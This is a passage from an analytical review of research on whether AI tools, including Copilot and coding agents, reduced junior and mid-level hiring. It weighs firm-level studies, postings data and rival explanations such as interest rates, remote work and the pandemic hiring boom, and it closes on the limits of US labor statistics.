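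*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) found that firms that adopted Copilot were about 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. New hires had about 5 percent more skills outside programming and no fewer coding skills. Probabl's interview with Mar Carpanelli, *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, gives the increase for entry-level engineers alone as 6.6 percent relative to similar firms without Copilot.

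This is the only one of the firm-level studies in which adopters hired more juniors. BrightHire's *What labor market data actually says about AI and hiring* reports that adopters also hired more experienced engineers, so the study doesn't show that they hired juniors in place of other workers.

Whether a firm hires in a given month is also a weak measure of how many people it hires. A company that used to hire six graduates every September, and now hires one in each of three months a year, is three times as likely to hire in a given month but hires half as many people. The research team works for LinkedIn and GitHub. Microsoft owns both companies and has an interest in showing that Copilot does not cause job losses.

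A more basic problem is that growing firms may be more likely to buy Copilot. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,425 large firms that already managed their code on GitHub's business platform, and it too found a small gain when it simply compared firms before and after adoption. Employment of software engineers rose by 1.8 percent, as did hiring once the paper adjusted for industry and firm size. But the adopters had already been growing faster. Their software engineering staff grew by 15.6 percent between 2021 and 2022, before the business version of Copilot went on sale, compared with 10.3 percent at firms that did not adopt it.

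To get around this problem, Raymond and Dillon used the timing of contract reviews. Each firm's contract with GitHub came up for review on a date set before Copilot's launch, and GitHub could use the review to sell Copilot. Firms with early reviews therefore tended to adopt it early, for reasons unrelated to how many engineers they needed.

A review raised the share of firms with Copilot by 19.3 percentage points after a year and lowered technical hiring by 0.087 in logs, or about 8 percent. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the whole decline must come from the firms that adopted because of a review. The effect on those firms is therefore

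−0.087 ÷ 0.193 = −0.45 in logs, or about 36 percent fewer technical hires.

The 95 percent confidence interval ranges from a 3 percent fall to a 65 percent fall. Junior software engineering hires fell by about 45 percent, with an even wider interval of 1 to 85 percent. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in departures or in junior hiring for systems and infrastructure work.

A contract review might also have led firms to buy other software or rethink their budgets, in which case the calculation would overstate Copilot's effect. Hiring of accountants and financial analysts did not change detectably after reviews, which counts against a general budget cut. These are early results, presented as conference slides in July 2026, and Dillon works at Microsoft's research division. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but I find its direction more credible than the increase that Baird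 and colleagues report. A simple comparison at these firms shows a similar small increase, but it becomes a decrease when the analysis uses differences in adoption timing that are close to random.

Raymond and Dillon also tested whether Copilot affects jobs because they are junior or because they involve a lot of coding. They used a language model to estimate, from a million job descriptions in online profiles, how much of the work consisted of writing, testing and documenting code. Hiring fell more in code-heavy jobs. Once they accounted for this, whether a job was junior made no clear further difference.

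This result fits part of the worry voiced in Utah. If the amount of coding matters more than rank, a mid-level engineer who spends most of the day turning tickets into code should be vulnerable too. But firms would have no reason to replace that engineer with a junior who does the same kind of work. Raymond and Dillon count mid-level engineers as senior, so they cannot show what happened to mid-level engineers separately.

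### Denmark and Sweden

Danish evidence raises doubts about whether firms' adoption of AI explains the weakness in young workers' employment. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys on workers' use of AI chatbots to administrative records of jobs and pay. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), they found age patterns in Denmark similar to those in the US payroll data, but the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged staff to use AI.

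If AI adoption were driving the decline in young workers' employment, the decline should have been larger at firms that promoted the tools. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, likewise summarize the Danish result as showing that AI adoption is not the main cause of falling early-career employment. They add that Humlum and Vestergaard found almost exactly zero effect on chatbot users' pay and hours, although these users' workplaces reorganized tasks and created new AI-related roles.

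An employer's encouragement is a fairly weak measure of adoption. Many people use chatbots without being asked to, which makes firms that encourage their use more similar to firms that don't. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a much smaller step than hiring someone to build AI into the firm's systems, as the US adopters did. Both results could be right if only deeper adoption changes hiring. Firms might also cut entry-level hiring because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they encourage its use today. The Danish result would then be weak evidence about AI's total effect, but it would still be evidence against the simpler explanation that firms need fewer juniors once they introduce AI.

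Swedish data show a decline in young workers' employment within firms, but do not link it to AI adoption. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that Lodefalk and colleagues combined job postings with official employment registers and compared occupations within the same employer. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of people over 50 has risen slightly. Because the comparison is within employers, weak business at exposed firms cannot explain the decline. But the study uses age instead of rank, and an occupation's exposure instead of the employer's use of AI, so it does not answer the question about mid-level staff.

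### Startups built around AI

Established firms have existing staff and routines, so a preference for a different mix of seniority levels might take years to show. New firms can choose their mix from the start. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) studied startups funded by the accelerator Y Combinator and other US startups with venture capital, nearly all of them founded in the past few years. They compared AI-native firms with other firms in the same industry and funding cohort.

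The AI-native firms were 25 percent smaller, and entry-level workers made up a roughly 15 percent smaller share of their staff. Together, these imply about 36 percent fewer entry-level workers per firm (0.75 × 0.85 = 0.64). The gap may be smaller among startups in general. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the AI startups in the broader venture-capital sample were only 12 percent smaller. If the difference in shares is the same, they would have about 25 percent fewer entry-level workers.

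The share of managers was also about 15 percent lower, while the share of engineers was 13 percent higher. Stan reports that the share of senior workers was 20 percent higher. These firms therefore have proportionally fewer junior workers and managers, and rely more on senior technical staff. The lower share of managers doesn't necessarily mean a loss of mid-level jobs, because managers aren't mid-level engineers and a firm with 15 people needs little management.

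The study compares different firms rather than following the same firms as they adopt AI. Founders who build AI products may need experienced researchers for reasons unrelated to how well juniors use AI tools. Kim and Koning attribute much of the difference to the product. A startup that sells software to automate its customers' work can grow without hiring large teams to do that work. The low junior share may therefore reflect what these firms sell more than it predicts what other employers will do when they give their staff AI tools.

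### What employers advertise

Job-posting data extend further into 2026 than most of the résumé studies, and they show how employers are changing the content of jobs. Wang and colleagues sampled 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They used language models to list the tasks in each posting and estimate which ones AI could speed up, giving each posting an exposure score. The average score fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 afterward.

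Such a fall can happen because employers post fewer exposed jobs, which the paper calls reallocation, or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they continue to post, which it calls redesign. Take an economy with two kinds of job, each with half of all postings, and exposure scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.4. If the exposed job's share falls to 45 percent and its score falls to 0.56, the average becomes 0.362. The change breaks down as

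−0.020 (reallocation) − 0.020 (redesign) + 0.002 (interaction) = −0.038.

The interaction term arises because the job whose score fell also became less common. In the real data from the third quarter of 2023 onward, reallocation accounts for 52 percent of the movement, redesign for 39.5 percent and the interaction for the rest.

Redesign accounts for 18 percent of the change in junior postings, 24 percent in senior ones and 45 percent in those classed as intermediate. The data vendor labels a posting junior or senior only if the text clearly indicates it, and counts everything else as intermediate. The intermediate group contains 87 percent of the sample, including warehouse and retail jobs with no stated rank, so its higher figure is very weak evidence that employers are rewriting mid-level professional jobs more than others. Employers' use of AI to write postings may also have changed the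 tasks they list without changing the job.

These percentages measure how exposure changed within each group of postings, not whether employers moved vacancies from one rank to another. A firm could rewrite every mid-level posting and still hire as many mid-level staff as before.

More recently, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the net growth in US software developer postings in the year to May 2026. Junior and mid-level roles together accounted for the other 29 percent. The figure covers only growth, so how far the mix shifted toward senior roles depends on their earlier share of postings. If that share were already 65 percent, the mix would hardly have changed.

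At the largest technology companies, the decline in junior hiring is much bigger. According to a report by the investment firm SignalFire, cited in Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026), hiring of new graduates and other entry-level staff at 12 such companies is about 65 percent below its 2019 level. Demand for experienced engineers has held up better. The comparison with 2019 cannot isolate the effect of AI because it also includes the technology layoffs that began in 2022.

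### Whether juniors gain at the expense of mid-level staff

I don't think any of this evidence supports the claim that firms are replacing mid-level staff with AI-native juniors. A study supporting that claim would have to find junior hiring rising relative to mid-level hiring in the same firms. Azar and colleagues come closest to that comparison and find the reverse. Baird and colleagues find extra junior hiring, but it came with extra hiring of experienced engineers and probably reflects the kind of firm that buys Copilot.

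Hosseini and Lichtinger, Azar and colleagues, Raymond and Dillon, and Kim and Koning all use Revelio's profile data and its seniority levels, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources. If Revelio misjudges who is junior, or if recent graduates have become slower to list their first jobs online, all four studies could be wrong in the same direction. Hosseini and Lichtinger reduced the problem of late updates by downloading the profiles again in April 2026, about a year after their sample ends. The Swedish registers do not depend on online profiles and also show young workers' position worsening, but they do not record rank.

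The claim could still be true in a way that job titles hide. A firm that hires AI-fluent newcomers, gives them mid-level titles and pays them less than their predecessors would produce the pattern Azar and colleagues found, with more mid-level positions going to people with fewer degrees, at lower starting pay. To find out, researchers would need to know how much experience these people had, how well they used AI, and whether the firm had turned down more experienced applicants. The task data show no sign of such a change at firms that adopted AI, but it would not appear in them if the newcomers' postings were counted as mid-level.

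Most of the data may also be too old to test the claim. The engineers at the Utah retreat were talking in early 2026 about agents that carry out long tasks largely on their own. Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample ends in March 2025, and the samples used by Raymond and Dillon and by Wang and colleagues end in June 2025. These samples mostly capture the effects of chatbots and tools that suggest code, so they cannot rule out a later shift toward juniors.

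The few figures from 2026 do not suggest that hiring has begun to shift toward juniors. Software postings have grown mainly in senior roles, and Anthropic, which has better access to agents than almost any other employer, has reduced the junior share of its engineering hires. If mid-level engineers are losing jobs to other people, those people are more likely to be senior engineers than juniors.

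## Rival explanations for weak junior hiring

AI has reduced junior hiring only if firms would have hired more juniors in the same economy without AI. Researchers estimate what that hiring would have been from a comparison group, usually less exposed occupations or firms that have not adopted AI. If a rival explanation is correct, the comparison is a poor one because something other than AI hurt the exposed jobs but not the others.

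### Three routes from AI to fewer hires

Suppose a bank hires 70 graduates this year instead of 100 because of AI, although AI does the work of only ten people. The bank needs ten fewer graduates because AI now checks the loan files they used to check. It leaves another 15 posts empty because managers expect AI to do that work within two years and would rather not dismiss people then. It gives up the last five to pay for software and computing.

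Each of these routes should produce a different hiring pattern. If AI does the work, hiring falls after a firm starts using it, mainly in jobs made up of tasks AI can perform. If firms act on expectations, hiring falls before they adopt AI, and it should recover if the tools disappoint. If firms cut payroll to pay for AI, the cuts should be larger where AI spending is higher, and should also affect jobs that AI cannot do. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with data on each firm's adoption date, AI spending and hires by occupation.

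The payroll study has no record of AI adoption or spending, so its comparison of exposed and less exposed occupations can't separate the effect of work AI already does from the effect of work firms expect it to do. The version that compares jobs within a firm also removes cuts that hit all of the firm's jobs equally, so it would miss much of any hiring crowded out by AI spending. AI also affects the comparison group. If data center construction creates jobs for young electricians, the gap between the groups widens even if no office jobs are lost.

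One objection to AI as the cause is that the decline came too early. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out in *Looking for the Ladder* that almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not release a business version of ChatGPT with privacy guarantees until that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large firms in a Census Bureau survey planned to use AI in production within six months. That leaves employers' expectations as the way AI could have caused the early decline. Expectations can stop hiring within a week, but few employers are likely to have trusted such an unreliable tool so soon.

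### The payroll gap with rivals held constant

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several rival explanations by adding controls to their comparison of occupations. Controlling for remote work, for example, in effect means comparing occupations that differ in AI exposure but offer remote work about equally often. The table shows the percentage-point change in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. Standard errors are in parentheses.

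| What the comparison holds constant | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work, by share of postings that offer it | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Remote work, by whether the tasks allow it | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
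| Interest rates, remote work (postings) and graduates together | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Controlling for interest rates and remote work barely changes the gap, while controlling for the share of graduates roughly halves it. With all three controls, the 95 percent confidence interval for firms present since 2018 runs from about −19 to +3, which includes both the original gap and zero. Each control also measures its rival explanation imperfectly, which limits how well it can account for that explanation.

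### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, consider the rate increases the most plausible cause of the weakness among young workers. In their data on US job postings, vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38 percent of workers in these occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent of those in the least exposed fifth. The two economists regard these industries as especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Postings in exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

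They also found that, within the occupations most exposed to AI, junior and senior postings have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and junior postings stabilized sooner. If AI were replacing juniors in particular, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones.

Google sells AI and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the decline began in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The parallel fall in junior and senior postings is weaker evidence, because postings don't show who was hired and the data end in August 2025. Since then, junior and senior postings seem to have diverged. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Indeed Hiring Lab figures for May 2026, when US entry-level postings were 7.5 percent lower than a year earlier and senior postings were 14.7 percent higher. The figures aren't broken down by exposure to AI, so they don't show that AI caused the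 split, but a rise in interest rates four years earlier isn't an obvious cause either.

The payroll researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which used other economists' estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. On average, occupations more exposed to AI respond less. Construction jobs, for example, are very sensitive to interest rates and hardly exposed to AI. Higher rates should therefore have hurt the less exposed comparison group more. Young workers in the most exposed occupations also did worse than average, whether or not those occupations were sensitive to interest rates.

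However, the estimates rely on interest-rate changes before 2020, mostly capture effects on goods-producing industries, and don't distinguish young workers from older ones. They may miss what happened when borrowing became expensive for software companies in 2022, so the nearly unchanged gap of 17.8 points is weaker evidence against the interest-rate explanation than it seems.

Meng and Chen had a similar problem with a different measure, which ranks industries by how their employment responded to unexpected interest rate changes between 2000 and 2019. When they leave out the most sensitive fifth of industries, the gap among young workers remains. But employment in that fifth fell only about 3 percent relative to other industries after the 2022 rate rises, and even that drop could be due to chance. The measure therefore hardly captures the effect of the 2022 rises, and Meng and Chen conclude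 that they cannot rule out interest rates as a cause.

Swedish data help separate the effects of interest rates and AI because Sweden's central bank first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.6 million job advertisements. It estimates that postings in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell, relative to other occupations, by about 12 percent after the rate rise and by another 6 percent after ChatGPT's release, though the second fall could be due to chance. The split also depends on how AI exposure is scored. With the score by Eloundou and colleagues, more of the decline comes after ChatGPT's release.

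Swedish employment followed a different path from postings. Lodefalk and colleagues found that, within the same employer, young workers' employment in exposed occupations changed little through 2023, then fell at an accelerating pace, reaching the 5.5 percent decline mentioned earlier. By early 2025 it had also fallen by 4.9 percent among 26-to-30-year-olds. Finnish researchers who used the same design found no such decline.

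The US within-firm estimates also show a clear decline only from 2024. Higher interest rates explain the first drop in vacancies much better than they explain the age gap, which kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall.

### The pandemic boom and its reversal

Employers in technology and other office work hired heavily during the pandemic. If they hired too many people, young workers would have struggled to find jobs for a few years afterward even without AI. If this explains the decline in junior hiring, the decline should be concentrated in technology and end once the excess is gone.

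The decline extends beyond technology. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, the gap among young workers is essentially unchanged, and it is only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms. From 2022, a change in US tax law stopped firms from immediately deducting the cost of developing software, which made developers more expensive to employ in the short run. That could have reduced hiring of programmers, but it is unlikely to explain weak hiring of receptionists and accountants.

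The reversal itself is harder to dismiss. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and its peak around mid-2020. It had fallen back to its old level by November 2022 and has dropped about 17 points further since then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a mere reversal should have stopped at the old level.

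Their figures also imply that the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. The fall was 13 points in the two and a half years or so before November 2022, a little over 5 points a year, and 17 points since then, slightly less than 5 a year. The estimated effect of AI is zero if we assume the earlier trend would have continued without it, and up to 17 points if we assume a return to the level of 2018–2019. The second assumption is more reasonable, since a reversal cannot go on forever, but nobody knows where these occupations would have settled. The pandemic might have changed office work permanently.

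*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), by Frank, Sabet and colleagues, also reports this early weakness. Meng and Chen calculated that the gap in household survey data would no longer be statistically significant if the compared groups would have drifted apart anyway after 2022 by even 7 percent as much as in their worst earlier year. With half-year periods, the result does not withstand any drift.

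### Remote work

Remote work could weaken junior hiring because new staff need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, New York Fed, 2026) describes a Fortune 500 company that hired fewer inexperienced people and more experienced ones when it closed its offices during the pandemic. After the offices reopened, the company went back to hiring younger workers, except for teams spread over several locations. The difference between teams is useful evidence because interest rates and the company's general prospects affected all of them.

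Emanuel and colleagues also estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. Unemployment rose by almost 1 percentage point among young graduates in occupations that allow remote work. In other occupations, the age gap in unemployment returned to its old level soon after 2020. They call the 64 percent estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it attributes the whole difference between the two kinds of occupation to remote work. Like other unemployment figures by occupation, it leaves out graduates who have never had a job.

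Occupations that allow remote work also tend to be more exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, find a rank correlation of 0.77 between remote work and AI exposure across 683 occupations. Studies that measure only AI exposure may therefore attribute the effect of remote work to AI. To separate the two effects, Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They estimated how the junior share of new hires changed with remote work and AI exposure separately, then with both together.

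The table shows the change from 2017–2019 to 2023–2025 for each standard deviation of exposure, in percentage points.

| | AI alone | AI with remote work held constant | Remote work alone | Remote work with AI held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by state and occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Comparison by firm and occupation | −1.59 | −0.45 | −1.88 | −1.57 |

The estimate for AI alone is large because it includes part of the estimate for remote work. In the comparison by state and occupation, the figures imply that an occupation with one standard deviation more AI exposure has about 0.655 standard deviations more remote-work exposure. Therefore

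AI alone = −0.41 + 0.655 × (−1.42) = −1.34.

About 70 percent of AI's apparent effect comes from the remote-work term. For the share of postings that require at most three years' experience, the AI estimate changes sign when remote work is included. Lambert and Schindler find the same ranking with other exposure measures, and conclude from simulations that random error in the AI score is unlikely to explain the ranking.

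They also looked at which firms actually offered remote work. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced the junior share of their hires and postings by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points relative to similar firms that did not. They had no equivalent record of which firms used AI, so the comparison between the two explanations favored remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different result from payroll data. When they hold remote work constant, using the same measure, their gap shrinks only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. One possible reason is that they defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used Revelio's seniority levels. Nobody has yet applied both definitions to the same workers, so the disagreement is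 unresolved.

Remote work cannot explain the weakness in AI-exposed jobs that people cannot do from home. Among occupations that can't be done remotely, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, young workers' employment still grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. In Sweden, postings for exposed occupations that don't allow remote work fell by about 21 percent after ChatGPT, while those that do allow it had no additional fall.

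Outsourcing abroad should mainly affect jobs that allow remote work, since contractors in other countries can often do work that staff can do from home. The gap among tellers and receptionists therefore suggests that outsourcing is not the whole explanation, although it may account for some lost programming jobs. A direct test would follow one company's junior hiring at home and abroad.

Holding remote work constant may also remove some of AI's own effect. Schubert finds in *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) that adopting remote work later leads employers to invest more in generative AI skills. Suppose a firm went remote in 2021, found it easy to add AI because its work was already digital, and then cut junior hiring because of AI. The regression would attribute that cut to remote work, because it includes the firm's remote-work exposure but not its actual use of AI.

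The timing also fits remote work poorly. Remote work surged in 2020, but the junior share of hires began to fall sharply only in late 2022 in all four countries. Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms changed their hiring once emergency arrangements had become permanent. That is plausible, but proponents of the AI explanation could equally say that firms needed time to adopt AI. Remote work probably explains some of the decline in the junior share, but the payroll results make it unlikely to explain most of the gap among young workers.

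### Education

Adjusting for the share of college graduates in an occupation narrows the payroll gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points, more than any other control does. Whether this weakens the case that AI caused the gap depends on why graduate jobs did badly.

The estimate falls from 17.9 to 9.1 when education is held constant, and this could happen for two reasons. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less well prepared, so that employers hired fewer of them for every kind of graduate job. Exposed occupations would then be hit hardest simply because they employ the most graduates. In that case education is a confound, and 9.1 is the better estimate. Alternatively, AI may replace textbook knowledge, which is what new graduates mainly offer. Education would then be the channel through which AI harms occupations with many graduates, and holding it constant would remove part of the effect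 the study is meant to measure. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations because both would produce the same drop.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. The lower end is uncertain because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. With no mostly graduate occupations with low exposure to compare with exposed ones, the estimate depends heavily on occupations in the middle. Among firms present since 2021, the lower end is 5.9 points and could be zero.

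They also looked separately at occupations with few and many graduates. Where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, young workers' employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. Poorly prepared graduates cannot explain this difference, which extends to workers up to age 30. Where more than 70 percent have a degree, young workers' employment fell overall, and exposure made much less difference. This is harder to reconcile with AI as the main cause, unless the exposure scores are too crude to distinguish one graduate job from another.

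### A market with little hiring or firing

According to Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management blames entry-level hiring problems on the general "low-hire, low-fire" slowdown rather than on AI.

Such a slowdown can create a large gap between age groups by arithmetic alone, because recent hiring affects the number of young workers most. Iscenko and Curto Millet give an extreme example in which an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age stops all hiring for a year and dismisses nobody. The 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, while the older groups stay the same size.

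An equally severe hiring freeze everywhere would hurt young workers in all jobs, but it could hurt those in AI-exposed jobs more. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them later. In less exposed jobs, many workers start at 18 and are still in the same job when they reach the 22-to-25 group, so that group may depend less on new hires. Suppose that keeping 100 young workers takes 50 hires a year in exposed jobs and 30 in others. If every firm cuts hiring by a fifth, the exposed group loses ten workers and the other loses six.

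To check whether different entry ages explain the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at groups with more similar entry ages. They found a similar gap among 18-to-21-year-olds and among young workers in jobs that don't require a degree, so entry age is not the whole explanation.

Meng and Chen's results give more support to the general slowdown. In administrative data, hiring rates fell for young and older workers, in both exposed and other industries. The rate for young workers in exposed industries was about 6 percent higher than the changes in the other groups would predict. Firms may therefore have cut hiring for everyone, which hurt young workers more because they depend most on new hiring. But, as with Tucker's figures, a hiring rate can also stay higher because employment, its denominator, has shrunk.

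A slow market can also keep young people out of junior jobs that firms continue to fill. *The Capability Transfer* cites Indeed data for May 2026 in which people with at least three years' experience submitted 76 percent of applications for entry-level jobs, and those with at least ten years submitted 30 percent. If employers choose the experienced applicants, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds falls even when the number of junior jobs doesn't.

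Rules that protect long-serving staff have a similar effect. Swedish law generally requires employers to dismiss the most recently hired first. Lodefalk and colleagues list this protection as one possible reason for the age gap in their data. They explain in ProMarket that exposed employers have mostly cut back on new hires and left posts unfilled instead of dismissing junior staff in large numbers. Such rules determine which workers a cut affects, but they don't explain why the cuts were deeper in exposed occupations.

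US evidence suggests that the gap does not depend on these rules. Union contracts often protect seniority, so Meng and Chen compared state-sector combinations above and below the median rate of union membership, about 5 percent. The relative decline in young workers' employment was about 20 percent in the more unionized half and 15 percent in the less unionized half. The decline was almost the same in states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions.

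### The same pattern after earlier recessions

If the industries now considered exposed to AI also shed young workers in earlier slumps, the gap among young workers is not by itself evidence that AI caused it. Meng and Chen tested this with the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44 in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI today, using the 21 states with data back to 2000. They did this for the 2001 recession, the 2008–2009 recession and the recent period. Each window starts from a one-year average, and the three end in early 2004, early 2011 and late 2025, respectively.

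| Change in log employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference (standard error) | −0.168 (0.047) | −0.193 (0.037) | −0.178 (0.046) |

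For the recent period, the triple difference is

(−0.143 − 0.082) − (0.023 − 0.069) = −0.179,

which matches the reported −0.178 apart from rounding. It means that young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 percent relative to what the other three groups would predict. The earlier falls were about 15 and 18 percent, and generative AI had no part in either.

A gap of this size, concentrated among the young, therefore need not be caused by AI. AI could still have caused this one, because different causes can produce the same gap. The earlier gaps followed recessions, and the United States has not had one since 2020. Meng and Chen calculated the same statistic for 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008–2009 recession, and nearly all the results lay between −0.084 and +0.083. A fall of 0.178 is therefore unusual outside a recession, and something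 must have hurt young workers in these industries.

In both earlier episodes, exposed industries lost young and older workers. This time the estimate for older workers is slightly positive, although with a standard error of 0.017 the true value could be zero. This pattern is more consistent with a technology replacing beginners than with a general slump. But older workers' employment grew by 0.069 in other industries, 0.047 more than in exposed ones, and that gap is larger than in either earlier episode. The positive estimate partly reflects a growing economy, so it is not good evidence that AI has raised demand for experienced staff.

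Meng and Chen tested whether AI exposure matters or just the broad sector by randomly reassigning the exposure labels among industries 999 times. When they shuffled labels across the whole economy, a gap as large as the real one almost never appeared (p = 0.002). It appeared about 12 percent of the time when they shuffled only within broad sectors, so a shock to finance or information as a whole could produce much of the pattern. But the within-sector test is less able to detect a real effect of AI, because exposed industries are concentrated in a few sectors.

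The data also don't show whether firms cut jobs mainly by hiring less, because the result depends on whether jobs that start and end within the same quarter are counted. Weaker hiring accounts for about 20 percent of the net outflow if these short jobs are included and 62 percent if they are excluded. Short jobs also played a larger part in the earlier episodes, so neither figure identifies AI as the cause.

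The recent gap differs from an ordinary slump most clearly in its timing. In the national administrative data, the triple difference averaged −0.076 from early 2023 to mid-2025 and −0.156 in the second half of 2025. In the household survey, it averaged −0.018 up to June 2025 and −0.127 from then until September 2026. The survey result nearly disappears when every combination of occupation, state and month is weighted equally, so it is weaker evidence than the administrative data. It is hard to explain a gap that doubled three years after interest rates rose by pointing to those rises or to the end of the pandemic boom.

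AI agents improved rapidly over the same period. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) studies job postings around the release of Claude Code 2.0, a version of Anthropic's coding agent. After the release, junior postings grew less where exposure to agents was greater, while the estimates for senior postings were not statistically significant. Other events in the same months could have affected these jobs, and postings don't measure actual hiring. But none of the rival explanations based on events in 2020 or 2022 predicts a change around the time of the release.

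## What national statistics can and cannot show

The gap that Meng and Chen found in the household survey nearly disappears when they aggregate the data differently. Neither that survey nor the administrative records are meant to detect the effects of a technology. US statistical agencies count jobs, hires and unemployed people fairly well, but they do not record why an employer left a vacancy unfilled. No regular national series combines a worker's occupation, age, rank and employer.

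### What each series records

The Current Population Survey (CPS) asks a sample of households each month who worked, in what occupation, and who looked for work. It is the only monthly official source with both occupation and age, so most studies that find no broad effect of AI rely on it. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) explains that the survey counts people as unemployed only if they had no job in the survey week and had actively looked for one in the previous month, so a computer science graduate who works ten hours a week in a bar counts as employed. The survey does not record workers' rank or identify their employer.

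In the monthly payroll survey, employers report how many people they pay and how much. The survey produces the headline figure for jobs added each month, broken down by industry but not by age or occupation. If a bank replaces ten junior analysts with ten senior ones, its job count stays the same.

The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) collects openings, hires and separations from about 16,000 workplaces. These data are the most relevant to the claim that AI reduces employment by slowing hiring, but the survey does not break them down by occupation or age. If software firms hire senior engineers instead of juniors, total hires may not change. JOLTS also does not record why an employer withdraws a vacancy, so it cannot distinguish a job that AI now does from one the firm can no longer afford.

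The QWI come from wage records that employers file with state agencies for unemployment insurance. The Census Bureau uses Social Security numbers to follow workers from one employer to the next. The records cover most private jobs, so sampling error is a much smaller problem than in a survey. This is why Tucker could study such a narrow age group. The QWI include workers' age and industry, but not their occupation.

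The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, whether they use AI and whether they plan to. A firm where one marketing assistant drafts emails with a chatbot gives the same "yes" as a firm that has automated its call center. The bureau collects more detail in its Annual Business Survey, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) counts as real progress since 2017. But the survey's questions change between editions. According to Beech, the bureau asked in the 2023 edition whether new technology had changed the number or skills of a firm's workers, without distinguishing between types of AI. The bureau has not linked either survey to its own records of who works where.

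Series based on employers' records also leave out freelancers, although some of the largest measured declines are in freelance work. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand in online labor markets for skills AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent. If a company stops paying a freelance translator, neither the payroll survey nor the QWI records a lost job.

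### How large a change the household survey can detect

The CPS has a much smaller sample than ADP's payroll records, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that this limits comparisons by AI exposure within narrow age groups.

Suppose 600 respondents in one month are young workers in exposed occupations. Another random sample from the same month would contain a slightly different number. The standard error of the count is about

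1 ÷ √600 = 4.1 percent.

A comparison of two independent months includes the error from both, so its standard error is √2 × 4.1 = 5.8 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 11 percent either way.

If employment in this group really fell by 10 percent, a comparison of two months would find a statistically significant change only about four times in ten. It would detect the fall four times in five only if the fall were about 16 percent, or 2.8 standard errors.

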